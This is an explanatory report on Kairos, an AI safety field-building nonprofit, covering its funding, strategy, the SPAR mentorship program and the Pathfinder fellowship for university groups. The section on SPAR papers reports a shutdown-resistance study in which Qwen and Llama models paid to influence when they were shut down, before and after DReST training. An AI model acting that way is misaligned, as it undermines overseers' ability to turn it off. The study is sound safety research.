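# Kairos: the SPAR research program and the Pathfinder Fellowship for AI safety student groups

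## What Kairos is and how its strategy changed

Kairos is a nonprofit that helps people start careers in AI policy and in AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm. Its two oldest programs serve people near the start of those careers. SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, matches newcomers with experienced researchers for three-month projects that are part-time and remote. Pathfinder gives mentors and money to students who run AI safety and AI policy groups at universities. Since late 2025, Kairos has added in-person workshops, a residency in Berkeley and a shared database of candidates, and it plans to open an incubator for new organizations in early 2027.

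People in AI safety call this field-building, which means adding people, organizations and infrastructure to a field rather than doing its research. For its first year and a half, Kairos did this cheaply, with a tiny staff and programs that could take in more people at little extra cost. It changed its strategy in February 2026, and by September it had $50 million to spend.

### The route into research

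Kairos's programs belong to a longer sequence of courses, groups, fellowships and jobs, the talent pipeline. In a joint post of April 2026, Kairos and Constellation wrote out the usual sequence for a would-be researcher: BlueDot, ARENA, SPAR, MATS, a junior research job, a senior one. (Constellation is a research center in Berkeley that hosts people and organizations working on AI safety.)

BlueDot Impact runs introductory courses. ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, trains people in machine learning engineering for technical jobs in AI safety, according to the grant description in Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator*. In SPAR, newcomers join projects proposed and led by researchers. MATS, also a mentored research program, is more selective and reports having supported over 630 researchers (MATS, 2026). Someone who finishes SPAR therefore often still faces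 a hard selection before a first job. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Zurek, 2026), a review of about three years of posts on hiring in the field, puts acceptance rates at many research fellowships below 3%.

### Founding and early strategy

Kairos's co-directors, Agustín Covarrubias and Neav Topaz, founded it in mid-2024 and announced it that October. The name is an ancient Greek word for the right moment to act. Kairos (2024) introduced itself as the new home of two existing programs: SPAR, then in its fifth round, and the Fieldbuilder Support Program (FSP), which was in its second round and later became Pathfinder. FSP had just moved from the groups team of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which supports student and local groups in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. Covarrubias had been CEA's AI Safety Group Support Lead.

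Kairos's main funder, Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025), soon closed its own funding program for university groups and handed responsibility for most of the AI safety groups to Kairos, citing the team's record of supporting them.

The early strategy was to build what Kairos (2026) calls "scalable talent infrastructure", meaning programs that cost little to run for each additional participant. Remote programs keep this cost low because an extra mentee needs no office space or housing, and the mentors are researchers who usually have jobs elsewhere. This allowed a very small team to run large programs. When Kairos advertised for its third employee in 2025, at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, its programs were already supporting hundreds of people annually.

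Keeping spending low had drawbacks, and Kairos now thinks it should worry less about limiting SPAR's variable costs, such as computing. It wants to hire research managers for first-time mentors and follow up more with mentees.

Kairos says it changed its strategy in February 2026 because it had a new view of which people the field lacked, more confidence that its team could carry out ambitious projects, and more money available. Two observations over the following months also supported the change. Promising participants seemed to start doing useful work faster than Kairos had assumed, and applications rose steeply, with SPAR's going from 2,400 to 6,000 in six months. Many of the new applications were weak, but the number of strong ones also grew.

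### Money and staff

The funder made two early grants to Kairos, in October 2024 and June 2025. Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies most of the funder's money, lists the first as $886,285 for advising, workshops, residencies and mentorship aimed at AI safety groups, and the second as $195,000 for general support. Kairos must have received other money in those years, because the two grants total about $1.08 million and Pathfinder alone had provided more than $1.4 million to student groups by mid-2026.

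Around the start of September 2026, Kairos announced $50 million in funding over two years from Coefficient Giving. Kairos described it as one of the funder's largest commitments to AI safety field-building so far. The amount is about 46 times the two earlier grants combined.

The staff has grown more slowly than the budget. Kairos had three people in January 2026. Its job advertisement *Head of Talent Operations*, from around June, listed seven, with plans to grow to about twenty. The September announcement listed twelve, with eighteen planned by the end of the year and ten positions open. Base pay for the senior positions was up to $270,000 in the San Francisco Bay Area. If all eighteen people earned that much, salaries would take under $5 million a year out of an average of $25 million, so most of the money must be meant for other things or for much more hiring in 2027. The announcement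 doesn't break down the budget, though it promises the new special projects team "a large initial budget".

Kairos's funding is less exceptional compared with its funder's other giving. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building of $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and an expected total above $1 billion in 2026, with $352 million in August 2026 alone. Coefficient Giving recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety lab. It said it was moving quickly partly because it believes transformative AI may be only a few years off, and partly because it expects a wave of new philanthropic money and wants organizations to be ready for it. It also said that it encourages organizations it believes in to bring it bigger plans.

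It did so with Kairos, which thanked the funder's capacity-building team, and Asya Bergal in particular, for pushing it to be ambitious and for "substantially shaping the strategy" behind the new plans. The size of the grant is weak evidence that the strategy is right, because the people who approved the strategy had helped shape it.

### The case for generalists

Much of the reasoning behind the new strategy appeared in the April 2026 post. According to the post, AI safety now has a greater shortage of generalists than of researchers. A generalist here is someone who runs programs, operations or organizations and does not mainly do research, such as a program manager, chief of staff, grantmaker or founder.

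In their post, Kairos and Constellation estimate that more than twenty research fellowships will train 2,000 to 2,500 fellows in 2026, while roughly seven programs for everyone else will train about 300. According to the post's notes, the research figure is a projection based on public and private information and extrapolated from data that ends in late 2024. The programs outside research include Tarbell for journalists, Horizon for people entering US policy, and Pathfinder.

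The projected total for research fellowships includes SPAR, which takes more than 400 mentees a round and runs two rounds a year. If the projection counts every mentee, SPAR would make up about a third of the total, so Kairos itself produced a good part of the imbalance it describes. The projection also counts a remote mentee who works five hours a week the same as a full-time fellow. The figure of 300 future generalists is probably too high, because most Pathfinder fellows still want to become researchers. Kairos and Constellation estimate that Pathfinder and the few field-building places in Astra, a fellowship at Constellation, lead to 5 to 10 generalist hires in field-building a year.

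The right ratio is also unclear. The same post puts the current workforce at a few hundred people outside research and a few thousand researchers, which is about as lopsided as the intake of trainees. A count of fellows can't establish a shortage on its own. Unfilled jobs can, and the evidence on them is more direct but also more anecdotal. Kairos and Constellation report that many organizations get dozens of qualified applicants for a research job. For a non-research job, these organizations often get hundreds of applications, but only zero to five applicants meet the core requirements of commitment to the mission, real knowledge of AI safety and general competence. The post doesn't name the organizations because Kairos and Constellation had not asked them for permission to disclose their hiring results.

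The explanation offered is that generalists, unlike researchers, can't see their next career step. A typical generalist runs a strong university group and then hopes that a field-building organization will hire them. Organizations won't give important operational jobs to untested juniors, who have nowhere to prove themselves. Starting a project unasked and becoming known for it was easier before the field filled up with institutions and established networks. On this view, the gain from an additional researcher is also shrinking, especially outside the top 10%, and AI may automate safety research sooner than most other work in the field.

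Hundreds of people apply for these jobs, and Kairos and Constellation explain why they still see a shortage by dividing operations work into two kinds. For "hard ops", such as finance, law and human resources, an organization can hire a professional who knows nothing about AI safety. For "soft ops", such as managing programs or talent, they think a person needs to understand the field to notice opportunities that an outsider would miss. If a capable outsider could learn the context in a few months on the job, many of the applicants would be qualified, and the shortage would mostly be a result of how organizations screen them.

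The authors also respond to doubts about whether a new program is the right remedy. They say research fellowships rarely produce generalists; in their experience, such programs take people who are open to several careers and steer them into research. They think motivated juniors learn fast enough to be useful even if transformative AI is less than three years away. They do not claim that generalists matter more than researchers, only that generalists are currently harder to find and that their scarcity limits how much of the field's money and ideas anyone can put to use.

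The post bases its conclusion on the fellowship counts, the hiring anecdotes, two years of running programs, and conversations with about 30 senior leaders over six months. It describes the conclusion as one its authors are "fairly confident" in. They also had an interest in that conclusion, since the post opened applications for their own program for generalists.

Zurek's review, from the same spring, agrees with much of this. It finds that generalist openings draw hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom satisfy the employer, and that few programs train people for such work. But it finds the worst shortages among senior people of every kind, including research managers and experienced researchers who could mentor the juniors the fellowships produce. Zurek writes that employers hiring for operations want someone both experienced and committed to the mission, but mostly find people who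 are only one or the other. A three-month program for ambitious young generalists would do little about the shortage of senior people in the short run. Kairos and Constellation also list founders among the hardest people to find, but Zurek found only anecdotal evidence about them.

The review is not a fully independent check. It contains the same figure of 2,000 to 2,500 fellows and the same division into hard and soft ops, and Topaz gave feedback on it. Zurek, who had been in the field for four months, warns that a handful of people and organizations wrote most of the material.

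Zurek wrote in the review that there are "close to no pools" of experienced field-builders outside AI safety, apart from people who organize effective altruism groups. When a commenter questioned the phrase, Zurek replied that such people exist but are hard to reach as a group, and that their job titles probably don't reveal what they do. Another commenter disagreed, pointing to the environmental, labor and social justice movements, which employ tens of thousands of organizers, and suggested that people in AI safety were looking in the wrong places. The exchange did not settle whether those organizers could do the work.

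### The new programs

Kairos's first addition was the Global Challenges Project (GCP), a series of workshops for students considering careers in AI safety or biosecurity. GCP previously had its own leaders and funding, including a $496,000 grant recorded in Open Philanthropy's *Global Challenges Project General Support November 2024* (2024). Kairos took it over when those leaders left for other work, and announced the move in late 2025. The workshops are in Oxford, Boston and Berkeley. Kairos expected to run six between June and November 2026, each for about 30 people, and plans others for mid-career professionals and people interested in biosecurity.

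Kairos now calls short in-person workshops the best method it knows for moving people already familiar with the ideas of AI safety into full-time work, though it published no figures with that assessment. The workshops also depart from its original strategy, because each additional participant needs space at the venue and staff attention.

Kairos and Constellation planned the Generator Residency as a direct response to the generalist argument. It was to run for 15 to 30 people from June 15 to August 28, 2026, at Constellation's offices. Residents spend the first weeks pitching projects and getting to know the field, then carry out a project with a budget and an experienced adviser. Afterwards, the organizers help them find a job, turn the project into an organization, or hand it to an existing one. Some residents can stay three months longer.

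The first cohort had 27 residents, and *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* describes their work. One pair organized a three-day workshop for experienced professionals thinking of moving into AI safety, which partly addresses the senior gap described in Zurek's review. Another pair built an eight-day program in Washington for 15 technical people interested in policy. One resident interviewed more than ten managers at AI safety organizations and wrote a course in people management from their answers. Two worked as chiefs of staff. Vy Tran explored a possible Kairos program, provisionally called ROUTE, that would place experienced organizers full-time with university groups short of capacity.

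Most of the projects recruit, train or place other people, so the residency has so far largely produced more field-building. The residency's stated goal is for a majority of job-seeking residents to be in full-time roles within twelve months of finishing. Nobody can check this before August 2027, but Kairos already calls the cohort successful. Other organizations have moved in the same direction, including MATS, which has opened a track for founders and field-builders.

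Talent Commons is a database in which organizations share data on applicants who have agreed to it, so that people who are hiring or choosing participants can search all of it in one place. Fellowships and employers assess thousands of people a year but have had no good way to tell each other whom they liked. *Someone needs to fix talent in AI Safety, Please* (Singh, 2026) reports that recruiters usually ask a contact at another organization for its list of applicants who agreed to be shared, search the spreadsheet by hand, and export the promising names. Kairos was piloting Talent Commons in the summer of 2026 with MATS, Constellation and its own programs.

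Kairos describes the database as "consent-first". Organizations contribute data on people who have consented, and candidates can see everything on their profile, add to it, or leave at any time. Kairos wants Talent Commons to become the default place to look for candidates. The closer it gets to that goal, the less free the choice to leave will be, because people who opt out will be harder to find. Kairos also hopes to build common application forms on top of the database and a way to track what field-building programs achieve.

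Kairos Labs, the incubator planned for early 2027, will give close support to new projects and organizations. AI safety already has several incubators, including Catalyze and Halcyon, but Kairos sees a gap in support for non-technical projects whose founders know the field well. Zurek lends this view some indirect support, arguing that incubators and funders usually want credibility, that people mostly earn it through research, and that there may be enough potential founders but too little infrastructure to help them. Kairos is also setting up a Special Projects team for short-lived opportunities. It used to pass these up in favor of a few large continuing programs, and now considers that a mistake.

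The names of these programs may change. Kairos launched a new brand and website with the September announcement and said new brands for the individual programs would follow within weeks.

### Warnings about growth

Comments under the funding announcement were friendly, but some raised concerns. One warned against scaling too quickly and advised Kairos to be ready to let people go afterwards, because otherwise its leaders would no longer know how to steer it. Another concern was that Kairos was spreading itself thin over many new directions and overestimating how clear the criteria for success were in each, though the commenter admitted to knowing little about how Kairos works internally. The staffing plan gives this concern some support, since eighteen people across eight areas of work (SPAR, student groups, workshops, Generator, talent operations, Labs, special projects and general operations)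 is little more than two per area.

Another commenter asked how Kairos would keep the people it trains from helping AI companies move faster. If AI progress at its current speed needs one safety researcher for every nine capabilities researchers, the commenter argued, and high salaries already attract plenty of capabilities researchers, then a shortage of safety researchers might be what holds the companies back, and training more would speed them up. A university group organizer who does not work at Kairos replied that Kairos screens applicants for concern about the risks, teaches them to ask whether a job at an AI company does any good, and supports policy work as well as research. The organizer also argued that safety is more neglected, so training one safety researcher would be worth it even if it also produced one extra capabilities researcher. The commenter was not satisfied and asked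 for a robust program that encourages people to leave jobs in which they are making things worse.

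## How SPAR matches newcomers with researchers

SPAR started as a project of one student club, the Berkeley AI Safety Initiative for Students (BASIS). In spring 2023, BASIS asked AI safety researchers around San Francisco for project ideas, then looked for students to carry them out. Twelve researchers from organizations such as Anthropic, Redwood Research and FAR AI took part. BASIS borrowed the name and many of the materials from Stanford AI Alignment, a student group that already ran a Supervised Program in Alignment Research.

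The round drew 96 applicants, 34 from UC Berkeley and 62 from elsewhere. Mentors accepted 38 people: 17 of the Berkeley applicants (half) and 21 of the others (about a third). BASIS showed mentors the Berkeley applications first, which may explain part of the gap. Most projects called for strong experience with deep learning or reinforcement learning. Participants who knew little about AI safety also had to take BASIS's student-led course.

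SPAR's first organizers wanted a program shared between universities for several reasons. Student groups had good introductory courses but little to offer a technically strong student who had finished one. Groups that ran their own research projects tended to run short of mentors and organizers' time. A central team could handle the administration for all the groups, and a larger pool of applicants would let mentors be more selective. The organizers also saw that some potential mentors weren't being used. MATS mostly wanted well-established researchers to lead its projects, but a graduate student with a good idea could supervise a team of undergraduates.

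They also hoped finished projects would show who had promise as a researcher. A commenter on their write-up warned that this signal is noisy, especially when a project goes badly. A good result is more informative, though luck or strong collaborators can produce one.

The organizers acknowledged several problems. They began preparing only about a month before the semester, and one of them had expected three to five projects but ended up with a dozen. One person did most of the work. They had not applied for funding, so they couldn't promptly reimburse participants for computing. They also left mentors alone once projects were running, which saved a lot of time but made it hard to notice when a project was going off track.

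Groups at Georgia Tech and Stanford joined for fall 2023. The organizers split that round into two waves to suit different academic calendars. The first wave had 18 projects, mostly in alignment research. Gaurav Sett asked for more work on governance and engineering when announcing the second. Student groups kept running SPAR until Kairos took over, starting with the round whose mentors were recruited in November 2024.

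### How a round works

Mentors apply first, and for the Spring 2026 round they had from November 5 to December 5, 2025, to propose a three-month project. SPAR looks for mentors with research experience equal to that of a late PhD student or a MATS scholar. Faculty, postdocs, senior graduate students and professionals at AI labs can propose any project within SPAR's subject areas, while junior graduate students and MATS scholars have to stay close to their existing research. Undergraduates can lead projects only in exceptional cases. Mentors must also explain in their proposals how the work would help reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI.

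SPAR gave mentors its decisions on December 15 and opened applications for mentees two days later, with a deadline of January 14. Applicants browse the published projects and apply to as many as they like, answering general questions and questions specific to each project. They don't need research experience, and many mentees have none, but a mentor may want experience with a particular programming tool, some legal training or good technical writing.

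Mentors then choose their own mentees. They can read applications as they come in and interview anyone they like, so early applicants have an advantage. A mentor who finds nobody suitable can cancel the project.

Because each mentor decides separately, one applicant can get several offers, and SPAR largely lets applicants decide which to accept. On its website from around early 2025, SPAR told mentees that it had no official policy on how many projects they could take. If someone accepted projects that added up to more than 30 hours a week, an organizer would check that they could manage. SPAR's newer advice to applicants contains no other rule. Some people join several teams, and one mentee appears on three in the Spring 2025 project list. Mentors may lose a favorite candidate to another project.

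The research period for Spring 2026 ran from February 16 to May 16. Mentees usually work 5 to 20 hours a week and mentors 2 to 10. SPAR's older guidance for mentors asks for a weekly team meeting and a weekly or biweekly meeting with each mentee. Mentees must also submit regular written reports, which give SPAR's staff some of the oversight that the Berkeley organizers lacked. Projects can apply for up to $30,000 for computing and other research expenses. SPAR did not pay mentees or mentors in early 2025, and in 2026 Kairos was still considering stipends.

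Each round ends with Demo Day, an online conference where teams present their work to researchers and possible employers. SPAR (2025) listed more than 40 projects for the May 2025 event, which had an hour of project displays, an hour of short talks and a 90-minute career fair with organizations such as METR, Constellation and Goodfire. Prizes for the best posters and talks totaled $7,000.

Judging by the same list, the experience varies a lot. Several projects had a single mentee. The largest, on value alignment in collective intelligence systems, had 24 mentees and two mentors. If both mentors gave 10 hours a week, the top of the usual range, that would be 50 minutes per mentee. After Demo Day, teams may continue for as long as they like.

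### The odds of getting a place

SPAR advises people to apply to many projects, partly because those who did so in Fall 2025 were more likely to get a place. According to SPAR's *Advice for applying*, 13% of people who applied to one or two projects got a place on at least one, compared with 20% of those who applied to three to five and 33% of those who applied to six to ten.

The figures can be turned into a rough chance per application. If a person sends *n* applications and each has the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one acceptance is

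$$P = 1-(1-p)^n, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = 1-(1-P)^{1/n}.$$

Using the middle of each range for *n* gives:

| Applications sent | Midpoint *n* | Accepted somewhere, *P* | Implied chance per application, *p* |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1–2 | 1.5 | 13% | 9% |
| 3–5 | 4 | 20% | 5% |
| 6–10 | 8 | 33% | 5% |

If every application had a 9% chance of success, someone who submitted four would get a place 31% of the time and someone who submitted eight would get one 52% of the time, but the real rates are much lower.

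One explanation is that people who apply to only one or two projects pick the ones that suit them best and answer more carefully. If so, someone who adds five hasty applications should expect less from them than from the first two. But the same pattern can appear even if everyone takes equal care, because mentors' decisions about the same person aren't independent. If a tenth of applicants would impress every mentor and the rest none, 10% would get a place however many applications they sent, and the formula would give a chance per application of about 7% at the first midpoint and 1% at the last.

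Another possibility is that keener or stronger candidates send more applications, in which case the rise from 13% to 33% exaggerates how much extra applications help a given person. The advice to apply widely is still sensible, since another application can only improve an applicant's chances and takes only time, but applicants can't tell from these figures how much it would help.

The choice of project probably also matters a lot. In Fall 2025, projects received between five and 249 applications. SPAR now labels projects that have few applications, but it warns that the label attracts applicants and places can fill quickly.

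### Growth and wider scope

SPAR has grown in every round for which Kairos has published comparable figures. The table compares those rounds with the first one at Berkeley. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Round | Projects | Mentees | Applications |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Spring 2023 | about 12 | 38 | 96 |
| Spring 2025 | 46 | – | – |
| Fall 2025 | 80 | 309 | – |
| Spring 2026 | 130+ | 400+ | 2,400 |
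| Fall 2026 | – | well over 500 expected | 6,000 |

The project counts come from SPAR's call for applicants for Spring 2025, Kairos's profile for Fall 2025, and SPAR's announcement for Spring 2026. According to that profile, the Fall 2025 mentees were in 55 countries. The Fall 2026 mentee figure is Kairos's forecast from around the start of September. It may turn out low, because before the Fall 2025 round SPAR expected to accept over 200 people and ended up with 309.

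Kairos doesn't say whether "applications" means people or separate applications to projects. It probably means people. In a 2026 job advertisement, *Head of SPAR*, Kairos said a round had more than 2,000 applicants, which fits the figure of 2,400 applications. Counting 2,400 people for about 400 places would also put the acceptance rate at 17%, within the range for Fall 2025. If 800 people had sent three applications each, half would have got in, far more than in any Fall 2025 group.

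On that reading, roughly 10% of applicants would get a place in Fall 2026, compared with 40% in the first round. SPAR has become much harder to get into even though it is taking many more people. Some of the fall in the acceptance rate probably reflects the rise in weak applications.

The range of subjects has grown too. In Fall 2025, more than 30 of the 80 or so projects were about AI policy. For Spring 2026, SPAR invited any project that might help the arrival of transformative AI go well. Eligible topics included AI welfare, the question of whether AI systems have interests that people should care about, and gradual disempowerment, the worry that humans could lose influence bit by bit without any sudden takeover.

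That round had about 58 projects on alignment, evaluations and control, 45 on policy and governance, 21 on security and 18 on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what a neural network is computing internally. There were also 11 on biosecurity (a new area for SPAR), seven on the philosophy of AI and six on AI welfare. These add up to 166, so some projects must appear under more than one heading. Biosecurity projects must help prevent or limit biological attacks that AI makes easier, but they don't have to be about AI. SPAR generally turns down laboratory work because the program is remote.

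Mentors propose the projects, so the mix of projects depends heavily on who applies to lead one. In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, Pranjal Garg treats the project lists of SPAR and three other programs as bets on what the next researchers should learn. At SPAR, many separate mentors make those bets, within limits that Kairos sets.

### Two projects that became papers

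In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), Xu, Dahmani and colleagues studied whether people and an AI model can make better judgments together than either can alone. This matters for overseeing AI systems because a human checker adds little unless they catch mistakes that an AI checker misses. The researchers credit SPAR's Fall 2025 round in their acknowledgements and state that the project would not have existed without it. The paper's 16 authors worked at universities in Japan, the United States, Australia, Britain and India.

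The team collected 1,886 questions from nine existing sources, covering expert knowledge, factual accuracy, long documents and the detection of deception. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered each question 20 times, and the team used its most common answer. More than 420 people recruited online also answered the questions. The team then tried several rules for choosing whose answer to use, based on how confident the model and the people were.

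The best combination was right on 69.3% of the test questions, barely better than the model alone at 68.9%, while the majority of people were right on 49.9%. These figures exclude one set of factual questions on which the model was nearly perfect. People were right where the model was wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so even a perfect rule for combining their answers would have reached only about 78%. The rules fell far short because the model was about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones.

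Xu and colleagues also tried helping people with the questions where the model was least confident. When people saw the model's two most likely answers with short explanations, their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. The model scored 37.7%, a difference of about one question out of the 122 in this group. Most of the improvement came from people accepting correct suggestions. On questions the model got wrong, their accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant.

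In another version, the model broke each question into parts and asked people mainly about the parts it was unsure of. This raised accuracy by 10 to 25 points on three sets of questions, though the experiment used at most about 30 questions from each. It made no difference on the three sets about deception, which are closest to the oversight problem behind the study. The researchers suspect that splitting up a conversation directs attention to its subject and away from whether the AI is being deceptive.

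The other paper, *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026), grew out of a Spring 2025 project called "Using RL to train shutdownable agents". The philosopher Elliott Thornley mentored the project's only mentee, Harry Garland, and both co-wrote the paper.

The shutdown problem is that an AI agent with a goal may have a reason to stop people from switching it off. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) summarizes an argument that Thornley made in 2024 about agents that can influence whether somebody presses a shutdown button. Thornley makes six assumptions, including that the agent's preferences are transitive (if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C) and that it plans by reasoning backward from the final step. It follows that the agent will try to prevent the button from being pressed if it expects to do better by staying on, and will try to get it pressed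 if it expects to do better switched off. Some philosophers reject several of the assumptions, including transitivity and backward reasoning.

As a remedy, Thornley proposes an agent that has no preference between courses of action of different lengths but still cares about doing well for as long as it runs. To train such agents, Cullen and colleagues used a reward function called DReST, which reduces the reward when an agent repeatedly chooses courses of action of the same length. An agent that can choose a short run or a long one therefore does best by choosing at random and then performing as well as it can in the chosen run.

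The team trained small agents from scratch with reinforcement learning and fine-tuned two language models, Qwen and Llama. A post about the work, also titled *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, reports that the small agents pursued their goals 11% or 18% more effectively than agents with a conventional reward, depending on the training algorithm. The team then tested the language models in a new kind of situation, where they could give something up to influence when shutdown happened. Before training, Qwen did so with an average probability of 0.62 and Llama with one of 0.42. Training cut these figures to 0.30 and 0.23. Interfering was at first the most likely choice for both models on more than half of the prompts, and after training on 1% or fewer.

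So the trained models seldom favored interfering, but they would still interfere fairly often if they sampled their choices from those probabilities. A 30% chance of paying to influence shutdown is too high for a system that people need to be able to turn off. The result is better evidence that the training carries over to new situations than that it solves the problem.

SPAR's contribution is harder to judge here than for the study by Xu and colleagues, because Thornley had published on the problem before this project and might have pursued it without SPAR. Both papers took much longer than three months. The shutdown paper came out in April 2026, about 11 months after Demo Day, and the complementarity paper in May 2026, five months after its round ended.

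### More supervision for a larger program

Work like this depends on mentors' time. In Fall 2025 there were about four mentees per project, so a mentor who gave two hours a week had half an hour for each. Adding mentors helps, and SPAR says it reached 130 projects without lowering its standards. At least five people listed as mentees in Spring 2025 were SPAR mentors a year later. They know the program from their time as mentees, but people that early in their careers may need help managing a team.

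Kairos's staff have also been stretched. In autumn 2025, when SPAR had more than 300 mentees, Kairos advertised for a contractor to work at least seven hours a week on tasks that included running workshops, helping with Demo Day and meeting participants one to one. By 2026, Kairos had concluded that SPAR needed more staff time than was available. Kairos also automated much of its screening and other operations because applications had jumped to 6,000.

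Kairos has since hired a new head for the program. The research managers it plans to add could also help spot projects that are going off track, which the Berkeley organizers found hard to do in 2023.

When Kairos advertised the job, it was still considering two other ideas. One was to pay mentees, mentors or both. A hypothetical stipend of $2,000 for each of 500 mentees would cost $1 million a round, which Kairos could afford from its $50 million. Stipends would make the program easier to join for people who can't work unpaid, and would probably attract still more applications. The other idea was to add a third round each year. That would create more places, but Kairos would need more mentors and staff, and they would have less time between rounds.

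## How Pathfinder supports student organizers

An AI safety group at a university usually builds its semester around an introductory course, often called a fellowship, in which students meet weekly in small groups to discuss readings on the risks from AI. The large group at Georgia Tech ran its technical course for six weeks in 2024–25, with 90-minute meetings of six to eight students. Two of its organizers, Yixiong and Parv, estimate in *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building* that more than 90% of the group's organizers and engaged members had taken the course, but fewer than 20% of the people who take it become engaged members.

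The rest of the semester goes to talks, reading groups and research. Georgia Tech's group held eight speaker events in 2025–26, according to its *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026*. The spring events drew a median of about 45 people in person. A reading group for graduate students averaged eight people. In the introductory course, technical cohorts ended at about half their starting size and policy cohorts at 85%. The organizers are thinking of having people do the readings during the sessions, because many didn't do them at home.

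Research has been harder to organize. Georgia Tech's organizers mentored six student projects themselves and expect only two to produce something publishable, and both are far behind schedule. They also encouraged people who had finished the course to read SPAR's project list and propose follow-up work to mentors, but nobody pursued a project independently.

Organizers elsewhere disagree about whether groups should do research. *AI Safety University Organizing*, a 2024 guide, collects views from organizers of 13 groups. They split seven to five in favor of research projects as a next step after the introductory course, and generally agreed on sending members to outside programs such as SPAR. A commenter from the University of Chicago's group, replying to Yixiong and Parv, objected that SPAR had become too competitive for first-year students with no research experience, and that a student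 group could usefully provide it.

Even a small version of this program is a lot of work for someone starting alone. In *Help us launch AI safety university groups by referring potential founders*, Chin and Rodskog (2026), the founders of two groups, describe two main difficulties. A founder, usually working alone, has to speak in public, become "the AI safety person" on campus, and trust their own knowledge enough to lead. The work also takes a lot of time, and the students best suited to it are often busy with other ambitious plans.

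Groups can also become inactive when their organizers leave. The University of Pennsylvania's group was quite active until late 2024 and then lapsed. In *Help (re)start AI Safety at UPenn!*, one of the two students restarting it in 2026 describes trying to regain access to the old group's email, Slack workspace and data.

### From FSP to Pathfinder

CEA's Organizer Support Program paired student organizers of effective altruism groups with experienced mentors, and in 2023 it began taking AI safety organizers as a pilot. In *Strategic Vision for AIS Group Support*, Covarrubias (2023) argued that AI safety groups needed specialized help because they had to provide technical training, communicate differently from effective altruism groups, and keep up with a fast-changing field. Covarrubias proposed turning the pilot into a separate program, FSP, and moving it out of CEA.

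FSP gave organizers three weeks of mentoring, during which their mentor helped them write a plan for the semester. Kairos reported at its launch that most organizers kept their mentor for the whole semester. Organizers who needed money could apply separately to Open Philanthropy's University Organizer Fellowship.

Pathfinder replaced both programs on July 22, 2025, when *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship* (Covarrubias and Topaz, 2025) announced that Kairos would now provide funding as well as mentoring. Open Philanthropy explained that it generally preferred to move its small grants programs elsewhere, and that Kairos could support organizers more actively. It still thought the groups' work was extremely valuable.

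Effective altruism groups were not part of the merger and continued to get funding and mentoring from CEA. Kairos promised AI safety groups about the same level of funding as before and a similar standard for admission, with slightly different criteria.

### What a new organizer gets

Pathfinder accepts people anywhere in the world who help lead a university group or plan to found one. They must know enough about AI safety to explain the main concerns to a beginner. In the call that closed in November 2025, Topaz included groups focused on AI policy, security or welfare as well as technical safety.

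The Fall 2026 application, Kairos' *Apply for Pathfinder Fall '26!*, takes about an hour and includes recorded answers to two short questions. Organizers apply individually, and Kairos recommends that all of a group's main organizers apply. Kairos makes most decisions without a follow-up call. Applications closed on July 28, decisions were due on August 3, and the program began on August 7.

Kairos then pairs each fellow with a mentor who has typically organized a group for at least a year. Under the Fall 2025 terms in *Apply as a Mentor*, the two have three weekly hour-long calls, as in FSP, and then meet "monthly or bimonthly". Mentors received $100 for the first three calls and $300 for continuing through the semester. Some mentors still run their own groups and are also mentees. In its next call for mentors, *Apply to be a mentor for Pathfinder*, Kairos particularly wanted more senior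 mentors, who generally have four or more mentees. A few experienced people may therefore strongly influence how new groups work.

When Pathfinder launched, each group got an initial $500. Further funding depended on a budget that fellows drafted with their mentors' help, covering things like food, room bookings, speakers and computing.

Most groups spend this money through their fiscal sponsor, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a nonprofit that holds and spends money for groups that aren't legal entities. Recognition as a university club doesn't make a group a legal entity. BERI gives organizers a card with a spending cap, while groups that are legal entities receive grants. Organizers no longer have to receive group money in their personal bank accounts, which Kairos expected to simplify their taxes and make spending easier to track.

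Some graduate students can also get a stipend for organizing. Kairos has not published the amount. In its Spring 2026 grant application, it asks how many graduate students will organize for at least 15 hours a week, not counting their own research. The published terms do not offer undergraduates a stipend, though they may also be giving up paid work to run a group.

Fellows also get a Slack community, a library with dozens of articles about running a group, and workshops on skills such as recruiting on campus and leading a course. The library goes back to Covarrubias's 2023 plan, which modeled it on CEA's resource center for effective altruism groups.

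*Pathfinder Fellowship 2026 for Students* (Ogar, 2026) reproduces the Fall 2026 offer, which has the same main parts but gives no amounts. The $500 starting sum and the mentors' pay are 2025 figures, and Kairos may have changed them since.

Experienced organizers who no longer need a mentor can apply for money alone. Under the 2025 terms in Kairos' *Pathfinder Support Grants*, they submit a budget for a semester or a year and get an answer within a month. But in the Spring 2026 form, *Apply for a Pathfinder Support Grant*, Kairos said it would process applications received by November 23 by February 2, ten weeks later. A group that needed money by January 15 to prepare for a club fair, an example given in the same form, could not count on having it in time.

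### How much the program has grown

Pathfinder and its predecessor grew from 15 organizers a semester to more than 100 by September 2026, according to Kairos. In Fall 2025, Kairos counted 65 fellows at 51 universities in 11 countries. At least 37 of those universities must have had only one fellow, even though Kairos encourages all of a group's main organizers to apply. These groups may have had other organizers who didn't apply, but some probably depended heavily on one person.

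The growth in the number of groups is harder to establish. In *Head of Groups*, a September 2026 job advertisement, Kairos takes credit for helping the worldwide network grow from "a few dozen to nearly 100". But *AI Safety University Organizing* already put the number at about 70 in 2024, the year Kairos was founded, and Kairos wrote of about 50 in early 2025. The counts are probably based on different definitions of an active group. Kairos had already given the figure of nearly 100 in autumn 2025, so its published numbers don't show whether the network grew over the following year.

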